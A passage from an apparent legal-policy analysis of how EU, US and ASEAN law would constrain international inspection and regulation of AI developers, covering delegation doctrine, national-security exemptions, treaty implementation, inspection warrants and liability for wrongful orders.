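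Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, sees two competing approaches in these cases. ESMA can act alone under strict conditions, while the Single Resolution Board needs the Commission to take responsibility for its decisions. She thinks the courts have not made clear when each approach applies. She also doubts that anyone can separate technical from political decisions as neatly as the judges assume, since complex technical assessments often involve value judgements. An agency judging whether an AI model's cyber abilities made it too dangerous to release would face this problem constantly.

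The AI Office avoids most of the legal difficulty of delegating power because it is a department of the Commission. Its decisions are legally the Commission's own, so the Meroni limit on delegation to separate bodies doesn't apply. The drawback is that the Office is less independent. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and the commissioners who approve a fine on an American developer know that the United States might respond with tariffs. A separate agency could be better protected from that pressure, but it would have less discretion.

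### National security and the German court

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a state need not supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The AI Act accordingly does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them.

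The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if a developer sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the civilian version remains under the Act. In 2020, in cases about phone and internet records, the Court of Justice held that a national security purpose doesn't by itself make EU law inapplicable. A government that shut out AI inspectors would therefore probably have to explain why.

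National courts can also resist, as Germany's constitutional court did on 5 May 2020 when it ruled that the European Central Bank (ECB) had exceeded its powers with a programme that had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds. According to the court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects against its aims. The EU's Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018, but the German judges found its reasoning incomprehensible and refused to follow it. Mayer's *The Ultra Vires Ruling* notes that the German court had never before ruled that EU institutions had acted outside the EU's powers.

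The German judges barred their country's authorities from helping to carry out any EU act that exceeds the EU's powers. Germany's central bank would have had to stop taking part in the programme unless the ECB justified it within three months. Three days after the ruling, the EU's Court of Justice replied that it alone could decide whether an EU institution had broken EU law, as European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records. The immediate dispute ended that summer, when the German parliament and government accepted the ECB's explanations.

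A German court could use the same reasoning to stop local officials from helping the AI Office, which relies on them for inspections. The court would have to find a manifest and structurally significant excess of power, which would be hard to show for duties the AI Act sets out in detail. The Commission's emergency power to block a model would be easier to attack, because it comes from the Commission's own procedural rules.

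### When a treaty body changes the rules

American judges have been wary of letting an international body make rules that bind Americans. The Montreal Protocol bans methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, but its members can agree on exemptions for critical uses. In 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which 7,659 could be new production. They also agreed that countries should take their existing stocks into account. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted the full amount of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, sued because the EPA had not reduced that amount to reflect the stocks.

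In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that federal courts couldn't enforce the treaty members' later decisions. If those decisions were law, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. Either would raise serious constitutional doubts. The court gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If the three countries' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, the court reasoned, nobody would say American law had changed.

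Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that it was narrow. The decisions in question filled gaps in the treaty instead of interpreting its terms, and no international tribunal had ruled on them. Two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice wasn't automatically enforceable in American courts.

In AI, this matters most for thresholds, which have to change as the technology does. Suppose a treaty covered training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and its council later lowered the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>. Other countries might accuse the United States of breaking the treaty if it did nothing, but an American developer could probably ignore the new threshold until Congress, or an agency acting under a statute, adopted it.

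Congress could plan for this, as it did when it wrote the Montreal Protocol into American law. The statute covers later "adjustments" that the members adopt, such as changes to the timetable for phasing out a chemical. Nobody in the methyl bromide case challenged that clause. A similar clause for AI thresholds would be useful, and it would be safer in court if Congress limited how far and for what reasons the council could move the thresholds.

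### How foreign inspectors enter an American plant

The closest American precedent for inspecting AI developers is the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it lets international inspectors into private companies. It works like this:

1. The State Department, as the US National Authority, has to authorise the inspection under the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections*.
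2. The government asks the plant's owner for consent. Under the U.S. Code, the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". An agreement about inspections at a particular plant can't remove that right, according to another part of the U.S. Code.
3. If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant. For a routine visit, a judge must issue one once officials show that the plant has to report under the Convention and that inspectors chose it properly. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a breach, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.
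4. The president can refuse the inspection altogether if it may threaten national security. The president can also reject an individual inspector, and no court may review that objection, according to the U.S. Code's *Inspections* subchapter.

The Convention gives states no general right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a president could obey American law and still break the treaty.

A routine warrant would suit regular visits to declared data centres, but showing probable cause would be harder for AI than for chemicals. If an unusual rise in power use is the only sign of a secret training run, a judge may want more evidence before authorising a search.

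Two smaller rules would also cause trouble. Inspectors can't examine research data unless the Convention requires it. An AI developer could describe most of its training records and test results as research data, so an AI treaty would have to name the records that inspectors may see. The law also forbids sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. The same rule for model weights would force evaluators to test them inside the country, which most developers would want anyway.

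### What ASEAN would have to change

ASEAN's Charter, in force since December 2008, commits its members to non-interference in one another's internal affairs and makes consultation and consensus the basic way to reach decisions. If a member seriously breaches the Charter, the others refer the matter to a summit of leaders, where consensus is again the normal rule. The accused government could therefore delay any response to its own breach.

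The Charter is less restrictive than this suggests, because it leaves intact the voting rules in separate ASEAN agreements. At least one important agreement, the 1995 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of South-East Asia, allows majority votes. A member can request a fact-finding mission to another member's territory, and the treaty's commission can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus.

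ASEAN could therefore create a binding AI body through a new treaty, without rewriting its Charter. The treaty would need a voting rule that excluded the accused state, a right of entry with short deadlines, and a tribunal whose rulings the members agreed to accept. Each member would also have to pass a law requiring companies to admit inspectors. If a government consents to these terms in advance, inspections under the treaty are hard to describe as interference.

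Getting the most important country to join would be harder. In 2002, ASEAN's members signed an agreement on smoke from forest fires. Indonesia, where most of the smoke starts, didn't ratify it until 2014, and members still need a country's consent before they can help fight fires there. Malaysia's consent would matter a great deal for an AI treaty because of the large data centres in Johor.

### Legal bars and political reluctance

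To tell a legal bar from political reluctance, it helps to ask what a willing government would have to change.

| Obstacle | What would remove it | Type of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An EU agency can't have wide discretion over policy | A change to the EU treaties, or a new approach by the EU's judges | Legal |
| EU states are responsible for their own national security | A treaty change, though courts can limit how broadly states use the exemption | Mostly legal |
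| A treaty body's later decisions aren't American law | An act of Congress, which courts might reject if it gave the body too much freedom | Partly legal |
| An American company can refuse inspectors | A warrant | Legal, but often easy to overcome |
| The American president can refuse an inspection | An act of Congress | Political |
| ASEAN normally decides by consensus | A new treaty with its own voting rule | Political |

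American law has allowed intrusive foreign inspections when the government wanted them. From 1988 to 2001, Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched the gates of a privately owned rocket plant in Magna, Utah, under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In exchange, the United States received the same right at a Soviet plant in Votkinsk. With the possible exception of China, no country now offers the United States anything as valuable in return for access to American AI laboratories.

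### A data centre that also serves the military

Suppose a commercial data centre has 100,000 chips. An AI developer rents 70,000 of them, and the host country's armed forces use the other 30,000 in a locked hall. A regional inspector asks to enter the data centre to check whether an agent the developer is testing there can reach the internet.

**In Germany**, the inspector works for the AI Office. The military hall doesn't exempt the whole site from the EU AI Act, because the developer's work is civilian. If the Act covers a model in testing, the Commission can fine the company for refusing access. But the Act's rules on general-purpose models don't expressly let officials enter a building by force, whereas EU competition law does, with the help of national police. If the German government closes the entire site on security grounds, the Commission can sue Germany, but such cases usually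 take years. The likely compromise is to inspect only the civilian halls.

**In Virginia**, a regional inspector has no right of entry today. If the United States joined an AI treaty and Congress copied the US chemical weapons law, the National Authority would first have to approve the visit. If the company refused consent, a judge could still issue a warrant, but the president could stop the inspection because of the military hall. The visit would only have to pose a possible threat to national security, and the president wouldn't have to consider whether inspectors could see only the civilian halls.

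An official from the ASEAN AI Safety Network could enter a site in Johor only with permission from the Malaysian government or the site's owner. Under a new treaty like the nuclear one, other members could vote to send a mission even if Malaysia objected. Malaysia would still have to make the company admit the mission. If the company were American, it might face pressure from the US government to refuse.

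A treaty could reduce these conflicts by requiring separate rooms, networks and electricity meters for military and civilian computers. Inspectors could then examine the developer's test environment and check whether the agent could reach the internet, without approaching the locked hall.

It wouldn't rule out a secret training run. By the earlier estimate, about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach California's threshold for frontier models in 100 days, so the military hall could hide a run of that size. A treaty could limit closed halls to 3,000 such chips, which would need more than two and a half years for the same run. Governments with large military AI programmes would probably reject that limit. They might accept security-cleared inspectors from their own country, who would report only whether the hall contained a prohibited run. Other members would have to trust those inspectors.

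### Who can sue, and who pays for a wrongful order

If a common body wrongly orders a developer to withdraw a model, the developer needs somewhere to challenge the order. In the EU, a developer normally has two months to go to court, and if the judges cancel a fine it has already paid, it gets the money back with interest.

Compensation for lost business is much harder to win. In 2001 the Commission blocked Schneider Electric's takeover of Legrand, another French maker of electrical equipment. A court annulled that decision the next year, but Schneider had by then agreed to sell Legrand. It sued for about €1.7 billion and eventually received €50,000. EU courts award damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law. This protects a regulator that makes an honest mistake in an emergency, but companies bear most of the resulting losses.

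Companies can have difficulty even finding the right act to challenge. Some EU agencies issue non-binding guidelines that companies can hardly ignore, for example because an agency publishes the names of those that don't comply. Simoncini reports that in 2021 the Court of Justice allowed national courts to ask it whether one such set of banking guidelines was valid, although companies still couldn't seek to annul them directly. Companies would need a similar route to court if an AI body worked mainly through guidance.

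International organisations outside the EU often have immunity from national courts. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the disease killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but the courts dismissed the case because of the UN's immunity. If an AI body had the same protection, it could order a company to shut down a model, or wrongly declare a dangerous one safe, and national courts could not hear claims from the people it harmed.

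The American chemical weapons law lets a company sue the United States if an international inspector takes its trade secrets, and the government can't claim sovereign immunity. Once the company has made a basic case that someone disclosed or took its secrets without permission, the government has to disprove it. If the government loses, it pays the company and can then try to recover the money from the inspector's country. It must also impose sanctions on the inspector for at least ten years, though it can suspend them if it gets full compensation.

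AI developers would probably ask for similar protection, because stolen weights could be worth billions. This protection would also give the home state a reason to supervise inspectors closely, but the threat of sanctions could deter good inspectors from taking the job.

A wrongful order could be expensive too. The developer in the earlier example makes €4 billion a year in profit from one region. If a regional body wrongly kept it out of that market for 30 days, the lost profit would be

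€4 billion × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ €329 million.

The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, so an AI body with a similar budget couldn't pay for many such mistakes. Its members would have to agree beforehand how to share the cost. They could also reduce the possible losses by limiting emergency orders to a few weeks unless a court extended them.

Victims of weak supervision have even less protection than companies. In 2004 the Court of Justice held that EU banking rules gave depositors no right to compensation when poor supervision had contributed to their losses. If an AI regulator overlooked a dangerous model, people harmed by the model would probably have to sue the developer rather than the regulator.

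### What would settle the question

In Europe, the most useful test would be a case in which a government kept the AI Office out of a data centre because its armed forces used part of it. The Court of Justice would have to decide how much of the site the government could close to inspectors on national security grounds. A ruling that the government had to admit inspectors to the civilian halls would give regional inspections a firm legal basis. If EU lawmakers moved the AI Office's powers to a separate agency, a developer would almost certainly challenge the transfer under Meroni.

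In the United States, a treaty would do more than a court case could to settle how much power the government may hand over. It would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, unless Congress passed the agreement as an ordinary law. The strongest evidence that the government may hand over substantial power would be a clause letting foreign inspectors into the civilian part of an American AI laboratory even if the president objected. Congress could still undo much of what the treaty granted when it wrote the implementing law, as it did in the chemical weapons case, so the wording of that law would matter as much as signing the treaty.
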